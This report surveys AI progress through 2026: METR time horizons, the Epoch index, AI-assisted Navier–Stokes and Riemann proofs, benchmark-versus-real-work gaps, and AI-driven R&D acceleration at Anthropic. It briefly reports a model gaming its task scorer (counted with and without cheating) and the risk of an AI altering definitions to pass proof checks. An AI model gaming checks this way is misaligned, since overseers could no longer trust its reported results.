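The people who entered a public forecasting contest on AI progress in 2025 did better. According to the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, they were about right on benchmarks overall, and their median date for AI better than humans at every cognitive task was 2030. But they predicted 88% on SWE-bench Verified by the end of the year, when the best score was 81%, and they underestimated AI companies' revenue by about half. Kokotajlo came 41st out of 413, and two of his colleagues finished in the top 16. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* describes the contest partly as a way to track whether the world is following the path in *AI 2027*.

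The contest couldn't show whose date for AGI was better, because entrants who expected human-level AI by 2030 scored about as well as those who expected it later. We would expect this if both groups see the same trend but disagree about what happens once AI does most of the research. Someone who thinks progress will then become ten times as fast and someone who thinks a chip shortage will hold it back can both correctly predict next year's benchmark scores.

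Metaculus users moved their date for general AI later while AI became much more capable. Their median was in 2031 in April 2025 and October 2032 by July 2026, so the expected wait stayed at about six years. They may have expected even faster progress than they got, or thought that better programming agents did little to bring the model-building robot closer, but the date alone doesn't show which.

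If a forecaster has underestimated progress on benchmarks, that is a reason to move their dates earlier, but it doesn't show how much earlier. Forecasts of how much AI speeds up research would be a better test, because people with early and late dates disagree most about that. According to Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Greenblatt expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. METR's higher estimate surprised the AI Futures Project as well. If that estimate is right, even forecasters who took an abrupt takeoff seriously underestimated the research speed-up that would cause it.

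## How fast measured capabilities have risen

Forecasters who disagree by decades about superintelligence mostly accept the same measurements of recent progress. One of the most cited is METR's time horizon.

### Time horizons

METR starts with a set of tasks, mostly in programming, machine-learning research and cybersecurity, and works out how long each takes a skilled person. Some take a few seconds and others more than a day. An AI agent then attempts each task several times. METR fits a curve to the results to estimate the agent's chance of success on a task of any length. The agent's time horizon is the task length at which that chance is 50%.

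The curve is S-shaped. If a task takes a person *t* hours and the model's horizon is *h* hours, the chance of success is

*p* = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*b*)

where *b* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the chance is one half. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, gives Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 a horizon of 14 hours at 50% and one hour at 80%, which makes *b* about 0.53. On that curve, the model would complete about 73% of two-hour tasks and 37% of tasks that take a person a 40-hour week. The hours describe the person's work, and the agent itself may finish much sooner.

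METR's published values rise steeply. The first four in this table come from *Time Horizon 1.1*, which METR published in January 2026. A correction in March 2026 lowered recent values by up to 20%.

| Model | Date | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Released March 2023 | 3.5 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Released February 2025 | 1 hour |
| GPT-5 | Released August 2025 | 3 hours 34 minutes |
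| Claude Opus 4.5 | Released November 2025 | 5 hours 20 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Released February 2026 | About 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Tested March 2026 | At least 16 hours |

The uncertainty around each value is large. METR's first estimate for Opus 4.5 was 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to more than 20 hours. For Opus 4.6 it was 14.5 hours, with an interval from 6 to 98 hours. The intervals are wide partly because the curve is so shallow. If Opus 4.6 completed 55% of 14-hour tasks instead of 50%, and the slope stayed the same, its horizon would rise to about 20 hours.

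The long trend is much more certain than any one value. The horizon grew about 200-fold from GPT-4 to Opus 4.6, and would still have grown 100-fold if the true value for Opus 4.6 were at the bottom of its interval.

Kokotajlo and Anthropic both estimate that the horizon now doubles about every four months, which is an eightfold increase each year. If the trend held, the 12-hour horizon of February 2026 would grow to 96 hours a year later, or twelve working days, and to 768 hours the year after, or about four and a half months of full-time work. These projections are sensitive to the doubling time. METR found that the horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025, which is only a 3.3-fold increase a year, but every 89 days since 2024, which is a 17-fold increase.

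Many people expect the doublings to speed up, because an agent that can plan and correct its mistakes over several weeks should be able to do so over several months. A reader of Todd's post objects that a junior programmer who can deliver a major feature in a few weeks isn't necessarily ready to plan and guide a million-line project over several years. If long projects need kinds of judgement that shorter ones don't, the doublings could just as easily slow down.

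METR can't yet settle this because it considers values above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. According to Todd, the longest task takes a person about 30 hours. Once a model completes most of the long tasks, there are too few failures to show where its success rate falls to 50%. Todd estimated from other test results that Mythos would reach about 40 hours.

Cheating makes the problem worse. Instead of doing a task, an agent may exploit a flaw in the program that scores its work. METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 and measured a horizon of 11 hours when it counted cheating as failure and over 270 hours when it counted cheating as success. If horizons double every four months, the gap equals about a year and a half of progress. METR considers neither figure robust. The higher one includes work the model didn't do, but the lower one may be too low, since a model that cheats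 on a task might also have been able to do it properly.

### One score from many benchmarks

A capability index relies less on any one set of tasks. The research group Epoch AI combines 37 benchmarks in its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Developers test their models on different benchmarks, and 60% on a hard one may mean more than 90% on an easy one, so a simple average would be misleading. Epoch instead estimates each model's ability and each benchmark's difficulty together, choosing the values that best explain all the known scores. A model whose ability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score about 50% on it. Epoch can then compare two models that were never tested on the same benchmark, as long as other models' scores link the benchmarks they were tested on.

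Epoch sets the size of a point by convention, placing Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, at 130 and GPT-5, from August 2025, at 150. GPT-4 scored about 126 in March 2023. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI began to release in September 2026, scored 167.

In *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, Epoch estimated that the best score had risen by about 15 points a year since April 2024, about 90% faster than before, which implies an earlier rate of about 8 points a year. From GPT-5 to Astra, the rate was about 16. Progress on the index therefore clearly sped up in 2024 and then stayed fairly steady, even during the year that felt dramatic to people in the industry.

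On Anthropic's own version of the index, however, Mythos represented about six months of progress in two, according to Todd. He guesses that Anthropic's version includes more coding and agent tasks, while Epoch's gives more weight to advanced mathematics. When he wrote, Epoch had not scored Mythos. The outside estimates that placed it on the usual trend were converted from Anthropic's numbers, so they were not an independent check.

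Todd thought the most likely explanations for the jump were chance and an unusually large increase in the computing power used for training. METR later found a sustained acceleration inside Anthropic, which makes chance a less convincing explanation. Progress can also speed up more in programming than in other areas, and an index that combines them will partly hide that speedup.

### How long hard benchmarks last

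A benchmark is saturated when the best models score so close to the maximum that it no longer distinguishes between them. Designers try to delay this by choosing problems much too hard for current models, but in 2026 the delay was often short.

Epoch's FrontierMath is a set of original mathematics problems whose answers a computer can check. The hardest group, Tier 4, contains research-level problems that could take a specialist weeks. When Epoch launched Tier 4 in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of its 50 problems. In September 2026, Astra scored 97.6% and then solved the one problem that no AI had solved. Epoch declared the tier saturated after 14 months, as the Chinese outlet QbitAI reported.

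The two scores are not strictly comparable, because Epoch found errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems and published a corrected version in June 2026, with 43 problems in Tier 4. Epoch may have marked some of the earlier models' correct answers wrong. But even if 42% of Tier 4 was faulty and the best model of 2025 had answered every faulty problem correctly, it would have scored below 50%, so most of the rise must be real.

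ARC-AGI-3, a test from the ARC Prize Foundation, puts an agent in a small game without instructions. The agent has to work out the rules and the goal by playing. People can solve every game. When the foundation released the test in March 2026, the best score among leading models was 0.5%. Claude Opus 5 scored 30% in July, and Astra scored 62.7% in September.

Astra also scored 99.9% on the same day, but with a different harness, the software that passes a model each new screen and controls what it can keep in memory. The 62.7% came from the foundation's standard harness, which treats all companies' models alike, while the 99.9% came from one with memory-management features designed by OpenAI. The difference between 0.5% and 99.9% therefore reflects improvements in both the model and the harness. The higher figure may still be more informative for a customer who only wants the job done.

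Benchmarks can also be faulty, as FrontierMath was, and thezvi noted in November that Epoch's reviews had found severe flaws in some common ones. Famous open problems in mathematics avoid some of these difficulties, because models can't have memorised answers that nobody has, and the problems were known to be hard long before anyone wanted to test an AI on them.

### Navier–Stokes

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids such as water and air move. Viscosity, a fluid's resistance to flowing, usually smooths out irregularities. For about 90 years mathematicians could not determine whether viscosity always does this in three dimensions, or whether a smooth flow can develop a singularity, a point where the speed becomes infinite after a finite time. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute made this one of its seven Millennium Prize Problems, each with a million-dollar prize for a solution.

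OpenAI announced on 8 September 2026, in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, that an internal system had proved that singularities can occur. The proof describes a vortex that spirals inwards while stretching along its axis, according to Mint's *What is Navier-Stokes problem?*. The vortex gets smaller and faster, but its total energy stays finite.

OpenAI says about 10,000 agents worked on the Navier–Stokes problem and found the proof after 88 hours. GPT-6 Astra then spent 17 hours translating it into Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. Willison (2026), in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, estimates that the 300 billion tokens OpenAI used on several famous problems would have cost $15 million at Astra's public prices. About $6.5 million of that was for the 130 billion tokens used on Navier–Stokes.

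People at OpenAI chose the problem, and the agents found the proof, according to the company. But OpenAI launched the effort after hearing a rumour that someone had solved two Millennium Problems, and it is easier for people to commit thousands of agents to a problem when they believe they can solve it.

The rumour concerned Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, and Levent Alpöge, who works at Anthropic. They had worked on related problems for almost a year, using both companies' models, and had a breakthrough in August. Their approach built on years of work by Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa. Buckmaster asked OpenAI whether it had trained its model on their sessions. OpenAI says its researchers and agents did not see the pair's work before it was public, but that it can't rule out that de-identified data from their use of its products helped improve its models.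 If that data did help, the proof would be weaker evidence of what the system could find by itself.

The Lean check makes an error in the logic unlikely. It gave mathematicians confidence that the result is correct, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026). Gulf News reported that in November mathematicians still said only that the proof appeared correct and had yet to be fully vetted.

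People also disagree about how much OpenAI proved. In its proof, a smooth outside force pushes the fluid towards the singularity. The Clay Institute's wording allows such a force, so the proof answers the official question. But many mathematicians mainly wanted to know whether a fluid can break down with no force at all. On 20 November, Buckmaster and Alpöge posted a 79-page paper claiming that it can. Faisal (2026) reported the next day in *AI Helped Claim the 'Real' Navier-Stokes Proof* that they had not yet released the numerical calculation on which the proof depends, so other mathematicians could not check the claim.

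### The Riemann hypothesis

Alpöge announced a more famous result on the same day. The Riemann hypothesis concerns the zeta function. For numbers above 1, this function is the sum ζ(*s*) = 1 + 1/2^*s* + 1/3^*s* + …, and mathematicians extend it to complex numbers. In 1859 Bernhard Riemann proposed that, apart from some well-understood exceptions, the function is zero only at points whose real part is 1/2.

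The positions of these zeros determine how accurately one can estimate the number of primes. There are 78,498 primes below a million, and the standard estimate is about 78,628, which is 130 too high. If the hypothesis is true, the estimate for primes below *x* is never off by more than roughly √*x* times the logarithm of *x*. A precise version of this limit allows an error of about 550 at a million. Mathematicians have written hundreds of papers on what follows if the hypothesis is true.

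Alpöge published a four-page note and a Lean proof of about 17 million lines. He wrote that he had found the proof with Claude and that the method also proves a generalised hypothesis. unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026) says the generalisation covers one family of related functions, the Dirichlet L-functions, but not all the wider conjectures of this kind.

### What Alpöge and Claude each did

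Alpöge worked on the proof with Claude for about six weeks, according to Business Today. thezvi quotes his account in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*. Alpöge had the two of them combine two quite different ideas in a simplified setting, then guided Claude to a similar setting for the full problem. He says Claude "far outpaced" him from there.

Claude's most striking suggestion adapted an older argument by Sergei Stepanov, who had proved an analogue of the hypothesis in which polynomials take the place of whole numbers. The core of his method is to limit how many points of some kind can exist by building a polynomial that is zero several times over at each of them. A polynomial of degree 100 has at most 100 zeros, counting repeats, so if each point counts as ten zeros, there can be at most ten points.

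Whole numbers have no obvious equivalent of a repeated zero. Alpöge and Claude used a chain of theta lifts, operations that convert one kind of highly symmetric function into another, to imitate the repetition. Claude proposed a chain of length √*X* for studying primes up to *X*, or a thousand lifts for primes up to a million. Alpöge expected this one line to make other mathematicians "fall out of their chairs".

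Alpöge himself is the source for this division of labour, and he works for the company that makes Claude. Steven Strogatz of Cornell University thinks Alpöge clearly played a central role and compares the pair to a skilful jockey on a very fast horse, according to Off the Kuff's *Has the Riemann Hypothesis been solved?*. It is unclear whether Claude could have found the proof with a less able mathematician guiding it. The result shows what an expert and a model can do together, and OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof is better evidence of what agents can do with little guidance.

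Brian Conrey, a specialist on the hypothesis, doubts that any human was about to find this proof. But Alessandro Masullo, an independent mathematician in Rome, may have been close to a different one, after almost 12 years of work without AI. He released an incomplete draft of more than 900 pages on the same day as Alpöge. His former thesis adviser, Brian Conrad, called it credible and without major gaps, though Masullo said it was not yet fit to submit. If his proof holds up, the AI will have saved less time than the 167-year wait suggests, though six weeks is still far less than 12 years.

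### How mathematicians checked the proof

Lean relies on a small program called the kernel to check that every step of a proof follows from the axioms of logic. An error in the kernel could let a false proof through, so programmers have written several versions in different languages (Hindustan Times, *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*), since a flaw in one is unlikely to appear in another.

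The maintainers of Lean and its mathematics library, Mathlib, certified the proof on 21 November after running it through several of these checkers. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that two of the checkers come with formal proofs that they can't accept an incorrect argument. The checks used an inert copy of the proof, so malicious code in the original files could not interfere with them. Andrew Sutherland of MIT separately confirmed that all 175,187 modules passed and that the main theorems use only Lean's three standard axioms.

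A valid proof can still prove the wrong statement. An AI trained to pass checks might slightly change a definition to make its task easier. The maintainers therefore compared Alpöge's theorem with the version of the Riemann hypothesis already in Mathlib and found that they matched exactly. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) had described that version more than a year earlier, so nobody could have written it to suit this proof.

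On 25 November, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic published two shorter versions of the proof, one of about 300,000 lines, written for readability, and a compact one of 76,000. Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo finished checking the compact version with software a day later and found no errors, according to Techno-Science's *Riemann hypothesis* (2026). ITHome's *黎曼猜想 AI 证明代码暴砍 99.5%* reports that Claude wrote all the Lean code for both versions, while people gave direction and suggestions. Much of the original's length came from building tools that Mathlib lacked, and its final argument needed 6.6% of the code.

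Mathematicians still lack an explanation they can follow. When Sernau's team released the shorter versions, no mathematician had read either one through, and no paper accompanied them. Rubinstein's account of the ideas, written with the help of three companies' AI models, had reached 265 pages but still left out the proofs of several steps. *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) quotes the mathematician Kevin Buzzard as saying, "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true." Conrad thought it outrageous that Alpöge had released a proof he did not fully understand.

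The philosophers De Toffoli and Duede go further in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, arguing that a proof has to give people insight. This is a serious objection for mathematics, since much of the value of solving a famous problem lies in ideas that help solve other problems. It matters less as an objection to AI's ability, because the system still had to find a very long chain of correct reasoning that nobody had found before, whether or not people can follow it yet.

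The Clay Institute listed the problem as unsolved on 22 November. It considers awarding the prize only after a solution has appeared in a qualifying publication, stood for at least two years and won general acceptance, so official recognition could not come before late 2028.

### How surprising the results were

The proof followed months of rapid progress. In May, OpenAI announced that a model had settled a well-known geometry problem posed by Paul Erdős. On 6 October the company released hundreds of results at once, including a proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis. The Riemann hypothesis says that the zeros of the zeta function all lie on the line down the middle of the region where they could lie. The quasi-Riemann hypothesis is weaker and says only that they stay at least some fixed distance from the region's edge. Human experts have since worked through the proof, according to Quanta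 Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026).

Jonathan Keating of Oxford had never expected to see even that result in his lifetime. He saw it as a new combination of many familiar ideas. Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge* reports that the full proof looked completely different to him at first glance, and that he called it "several orders of magnitude more shocking". If he is right that its ideas are new, the proof is further evidence against Narayanan's doubts about AI's creativity.

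Forecasters were surprised too. Superforecasters had given a 10% chance that anyone would solve another Millennium Problem by the end of 2026, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*. A week before a proof of the Riemann hypothesis was announced, Metaculus users expected one in about 2035. Five weeks before the announcement, the mathematician Terence Tao had suggested "maybe 2050". Claude, when asked how likely a proof was in the following 40 days, said 0.05%.

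### Tasks that a computer can check

All these measures use tasks with a clear goal and a reliable way to tell whether the agent has reached it. A program can score most of METR's tasks, FrontierMath has an answer key, and an ARC-AGI-3 game registers when a player wins. The Riemann hypothesis is an extreme case, because its goal had been fixed since 1859 and Lean can check any attempted proof, however strange or long. With a clear goal and a reliable check, an AI can try a huge number of approaches and keep only what works. Developers can also use such checks to train the next model.

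Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about superintelligence for decades, sees the Riemann proof as a sign of danger. According to thezvi, he thinks the methods behind it should "make AI very good at anything you can definitely test", including improving AI. *Understanding AI*, by contrast, takes seriously the possibility that a model can solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding.

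They could both be right, because the skills may spread quickly through work that a computer can check and slowly through everything else. Developers can't test a wedding plan a million times overnight, for example, because the couple may not know whether it is good until the day itself, and people may disagree about it even then.

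## Whether test scores overstate what AI does in real work

In 2026, OpenAI and Google published some of their figures on how often AI agents succeed at the work their own researchers give them. Ramez Naam, a futurist and science-fiction writer known for his early predictions about solar power and batteries, compared these figures with the benchmark trends. He had already been sceptical of recursive self-improvement in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026). In November, he argued in *The Real World vs the Graphs* that the best-known charts are "badly misleading" about what AI can do now and how fast it will improve.

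### Naam's comparison

Naam uses the 80% time horizon, which was about four hours for Claude Mythos Preview on METR's tests in early 2026. For newer models, he relies on a rule of thumb that this horizon doubles with every five-point gain on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Scores rise by about 15 points a year, which implies a doubling every four months.

On real research tasks, Naam puts the 80% horizon, the length of task that AI completes 80% of the time, at about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. The benchmark trend implies roughly six hours for Google and nine for OpenAI, which is 41 and 33 times as long. He had already raised the 16-minute figure to allow for ambiguous or impossible requests and for faults in the agents' tools.

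Part of this gap may come from differences in how people measure task length. METR times generally skilled programmers, and Naam notes that a specialist might be up to ten times as fast. Suppose a bug would take a capable newcomer ten hours and the person who wrote the code one hour. An agent that fixes it has completed a ten-hour task by METR's standard, but a company might record it as a one-hour task. If the full factor of ten applied, the gap at OpenAI would shrink from 33-fold to about 3.3-fold, or less than two doublings. Nobody knows the right correction. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, objects that the human times come from a very small and biased sample of METR's peers.

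Naam also says that *AI 2027* overestimated real task lengths more than 100-fold. This comparison is less useful, because the scenario was fast even by its authors' standards. Naam acknowledges they warned that benchmark times differ from real ones.

### What OpenAI counted as success

OpenAI published its first figures in September, in *Research acceleration* (2026). It used an AI agent to classify researchers' requests to agents as successes or failures, and grouped them by how long a person would have needed. It left out requests whose outcome was uncertain, which may have overstated the agents' success, because it is easier to tell whether an agent fixed a bug than whether it found a promising idea.

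In the six months before the report, people also intervened at least once in more than half of the agents' successes on tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. OpenAI still announced that it had built an "automated research intern", which it defined as a system that carries out well-defined tasks under human direction.

OpenAI's November update, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, reports how often agents completed tasks on their own. Between March and October, their success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks of two to four hours and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours.

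These rates allow a rough check of Naam's claim about growth. If the two groups are treated as three-hour and six-hour tasks, METR's S-shaped curve gives a 50% horizon of about 54 minutes in March and 2 hours 20 minutes in October. At that rate the horizon doubles every five months, only a little slower than on METR's tests. The 80% horizon rises only from about 13 minutes to 17, but this estimate is much less certain because it extends the curve to tasks far shorter than those OpenAI reported. It still fits Naam's finding that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew far more slowly from June to October than the benchmark trends predicted.

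Agents therefore seem to be completing many more long tasks while still failing at a fair number of short ones. Their success depends heavily on the kind of work. OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79% of requests to monitor a training run, but only 35% of requests to launch one and 25% of requests to write code for running finished models. The Russian report *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) adds that they answered 72% of technical questions successfully but built only 29% of the environments researchers requested for training and testing models. If agents are bad at one common kind of work even when the task is short, their overall 80% horizon will stay low however well they do at the rest.

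### Why real tasks are harder

Most benchmark tasks need a result that a program can score, so designers leave out work that depends on someone's judgement. Witkin quotes METR's own list of other differences from real work: none of METR's original tasks involved other autonomous agents, few required careful use of a limited resource, and very few punished mistakes. An agent that deletes the wrong file in a test can often start again, but the same mistake at a company might destroy a week's results.

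Lee (2026) points out in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that real tasks also depend on other tasks and other people. A task's goals may change halfway through, and people may disagree about whether the result is good. A researcher might ask an agent to rerun last week's experiment with cleaner data. Her colleagues know which of three experiments she means and which data she distrusts, but the agent may have to guess. Naam's allowance for ambiguous requests is reasonable for measuring a model's ability, but too generous for measuring how much work the model can take over, because people often make ambiguous requests.

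Training can widen the gap between test scores and real work, because it works best on the kinds of task that are easiest to put in a benchmark. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) contrasts coding and mathematics with choosing a new research direction, where success is poorly defined or takes a long time to confirm.

Narayanan also distinguishes handing over tasks from automating a whole job. Someone has to notice that a task needs doing, describe it, and decide what to do with the result. He expects people to keep this work because it is hard to specify. An agent could then complete every task it was given and still leave its users with a lot to do.

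### How reliable an agent has to be

A 50% horizon is weak evidence of reliable performance, as Marcus argues in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*. An agent that gets each step right 95% of the time will complete a ten-step job only about 60% of the time if nobody catches its errors. To reach 80%, it would need to get each step right 97.8% of the time. If its accuracy stayed at 95% but half of its mistakes were corrected, it would complete the job about 78% of the time.

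An agent that fails about half the time can still be very useful if its work is easy to check. Suppose a researcher gives an agent a task that would take her three hours, and she needs 20 minutes to explain it and check the result. If the agent succeeds 46% of the time and its failures are worthless, she saves an average of 63 minutes per attempt. But if explaining and checking take two hours, she loses an average of 37 minutes.

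The first case may help explain an internal poll at OpenAI, in which 27 of 28 researchers preferred the newest internal model to a mid-career engineer and a model from 2024, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026). The second case happens too. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports that work that looks finished can contain mistakes that take people a lot of time to correct.

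### Independent trials

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor et al., 2026) reports the most detailed outside test of AI on open-ended research. The test used the central questions of two unpublished papers that researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One question concerned the personas that language models adopt, and the other how to detect when tables of data have changed in ways that make a model unreliable. An agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 tried to write a publishable paper on each question, with six days, $3,000 to spend on the model, and further credits for experiments. Researchers who had written the original papers graded the results from 1 to 6 and gave one a 2 and the other a 1, both clear rejections.

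The agents did all the engineering. They found and fixed faults in rented computers, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers. People stepped in only for things like a software bug, a deadline extension and a request for clearer writing. Nine of the 11 collaborators who answered a question about this beforehand were too pessimistic, expecting the agents to get stuck in errors they couldn't resolve.

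The agents did much worse at deciding what to pursue. The one working on personas planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. Both dropped promising ideas after small, weak experiments and finished with more than half their model budget unspent. AI reviewers found many of the faults human graders later found, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats instead of changing the research. They also ignored the nine-page limit, which alone would have disqualified both papers.

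Two papers are a very small sample. The graders knew AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own ways of answering the questions. Narayanan and Kapoor, who helped run the study, had already argued that AI is a normal technology. But the grades were far below the standard for acceptance, and GPT-5.6 Sol, running on OpenAI's own agent software, failed in much the same ways on one of the papers. The results show what good models could do in mid-2026, and developers have since released stronger ones.

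METR found a similar division with newer models. Its 20 November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and the length of tasks models can finish is doubling roughly every 3.6 months, according to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026). But when METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff judged none of the designs useful, Newsroom America reports. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

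The designs can get better while the count of useful evaluations stays at zero, so this result is weak evidence about the trend. Tests of judgement have a deeper problem, because experts may disagree about the answers. Zvi Mowshowitz describes Anthropic's TASTE benchmark, which measures judgement in AI safety research. Once the testers remove a shortcut, newer models score worse than older ones, and some score below chance. Guessing would give a score near chance, so scores below that suggest that these models consistently prefer different answers. They may have poor judgement, or a different philosophy of research from the people who wrote the test.

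AI agents can struggle even when the goal is clear. Earlier in 2026, METR gave six models up to $10,000 per run to speed up the training of a small language model, a task volunteers had competed on since 2024. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that people spent about $2,500 for each one-percent gain. The two best models gained only about 1% and 1.5%, and beyond $3,300 people were always better value than any of the models. The volunteers had already found most of the easy improvements. Kirgis and colleagues also cite a much larger automated search on the same problem, whose organisers say their agents beat the human baseline. Agents may therefore need many more attempts than people, which matters less when attempts are cheap.

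### What the critics may be missing

People tend to give AI harder work as it improves. A researcher who once asked an agent to fix a single function may now ask it to design an entire experiment. Her success rate can then stay flat even though the agent has become much better. Grouping tasks by length removes only part of this effect, because two three-hour tasks can differ greatly in difficulty. OpenAI says its researchers have been delegating longer and more high-level tasks.

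But changes in the mix of tasks can also exaggerate progress. In its September report, OpenAI wrote that the use of agents for technical help and for monitoring training runs had grown especially fast, and agents do best at these tasks. Suppose agents' success rate stays at 79% on monitoring and 25% on a certain kind of coding. If monitoring grows from a fifth of their work to half, and the rest is this coding, their overall success rate rises from 36% to 52%, although they have not improved at either task. According to Infobae, OpenAI warned in November that changes in what researchers delegate might explain part of the improvement it reported.

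A large gap between tests and real work would also matter less if both followed the same trend. A 33-fold gap is about five doublings, so at one doubling every four months, real work would be only about 20 months behind. Naam accepts that exponential growth can close such gaps quickly, so his claim about slower growth matters more than the 33-fold figure. The rough estimates above seem to support that claim at 80% success, but much less so at 50%.

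Agents have also completed some very long real projects. Business Today's *Gemini 4 Argon explained* reports that Google's agents are helping to translate programs, some of more than 800,000 lines, into Rust, a programming language designed to prevent common memory errors. The translation can be checked against the original program, since both should behave the same way. OpenAI's agents had a similar check on the Navier–Stokes problem, where Lean could verify the proof. These projects show that length alone doesn't make agents fail, but they are weaker evidence about long projects without such a check.

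In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), Benjamin Todd finds that progress over the previous 18 months was faster than superforecasters, AI researchers and he himself had expected. This is a good reason to distrust forecasts that assume progress is about to stall. But someone can underestimate how fast models will improve and still overestimate how much of a researcher's daily work they can take over.

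### Data that would settle it

The best test would be to give every new model the same set of real tasks. OpenAI could take requests its researchers made in March, restore the files as they were then, and have its latest agents try them again. If success on these old tasks rose much faster than the published rates, researchers must have been giving the agents harder work as they improved. If the 80% horizon barely moved even on the same tasks, Naam would be right that benchmark trends overstate progress in dependable work.

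Specialists would also have to do a sample of the tasks themselves, so that everyone measured task length the same way. Companies should publish how many outcomes they could not classify and how many minutes people spent explaining, checking and correcting. OpenAI's September report counts a task as having an intervention whether the agent needed one two-minute correction or an afternoon of help.

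Only OpenAI has published detailed figures covering several months. Google has released one similar chart covering a single period, and its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) concludes that people remain involved even as parts of AI research become automated. Naam criticises Anthropic for releasing less detail than OpenAI and for having METR redact the most compelling evidence from its report on the company.

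For open-ended research, the most useful evidence would come from more trials like the one by Kirgis and colleagues, who plan to test newer models on a larger set of papers. Ideally the graders would not know which papers AI had written. If they began to accept the agents' papers about as often as those written by humans, it would be hard to argue that the rapid gains are limited to tasks a computer can check.

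## Whether AI is speeding up its own development

METR has had more access than the public to the internal evidence that Naam wanted published. From 12 August to 29 October 2026, its staff studied how much AI speeds up research and development (R&D) at Anthropic. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, led Lifland and colleagues to move their forecasts earlier. It concludes that Anthropic is probably improving its models about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, and that most of the extra speed probably comes from AI.

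### What METR found

Anthropic gave METR benchmark scores for unreleased models, records of how efficient its training had become, figures on staff and computing power, and internal surveys. METR also held about 15 interviews with key employees, though these excluded the most sensitive topics. In a small number of cases, Anthropic withheld information METR had asked for.

The main measurement METR could publish uses AECI, Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR estimates that Anthropic's scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8.

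Much of this is invisible from outside. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that three unreleased models, which METR calls Models 2, 3 and 4, finished training between July and October. Mowshowitz writes on his blog, TheZvi, that someone who looked only at public models could argue that Mythos was a single jump and that the pace was otherwise unchanged. The newer internal models make that argument hard to defend. They may also help explain why Epoch's index, which covers many companies' models, rose fairly steadily over the same year.

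METR is confident that the acceleration did not come from faster growth in the computing power Anthropic uses for training. That leaves better methods, better data, more or better staff, and help from AI. METR thinks AI's contribution grew over time and that other causes probably played a large part in late 2025. Employees said that AI mostly speeds up research by assisting people, but METR saw some signs that work AI does entirely by itself will soon matter more.

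METR also looked for bottlenecks that might stop progress in the next 12 months, such as a shortage of data, new algorithms, or computing power for training and experiments. It found no evidence of a significant one. But its view changed several times as Anthropic provided more detail, so METR is not confident in its current conclusion.

### How much of the speed-up comes from AI

METR thinks AI probably accounts for most of the acceleration, but it is very unsure of the share. If the share is 80%, the figure behind the 1.7 in Lifland and colleagues' forecasts, AI adds 0.8 × 0.9, or about 0.7, to the old pace of 1. Assuming that the causes multiply instead of adding up also gives about 1.7 (1.9 to the power of 0.8).

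The uncertainty in the index matters more. If AI's share is 80%, the speed-up from AI is 1.4 times at the bottom of METR's interval and 2.4 times at the top. If AI's share were only 60% and the pace 1.5, the speed-up would be 1.3 times.

People outside an AI company can't work out how much of its progress comes from using AI. Thomas points out in *Claude aide Anthropic à développer ses prochains modèles* that a company's methods, data and organisation can all change while its staff start using better AI. If a team gets a new model and a new manager in the same month, its results don't show which of them helped.

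### How far to trust the estimate

METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and disclose that they depended on the redacted evidence. METR acknowledges that readers have to rely on its judgement far more than they should on a question this important.

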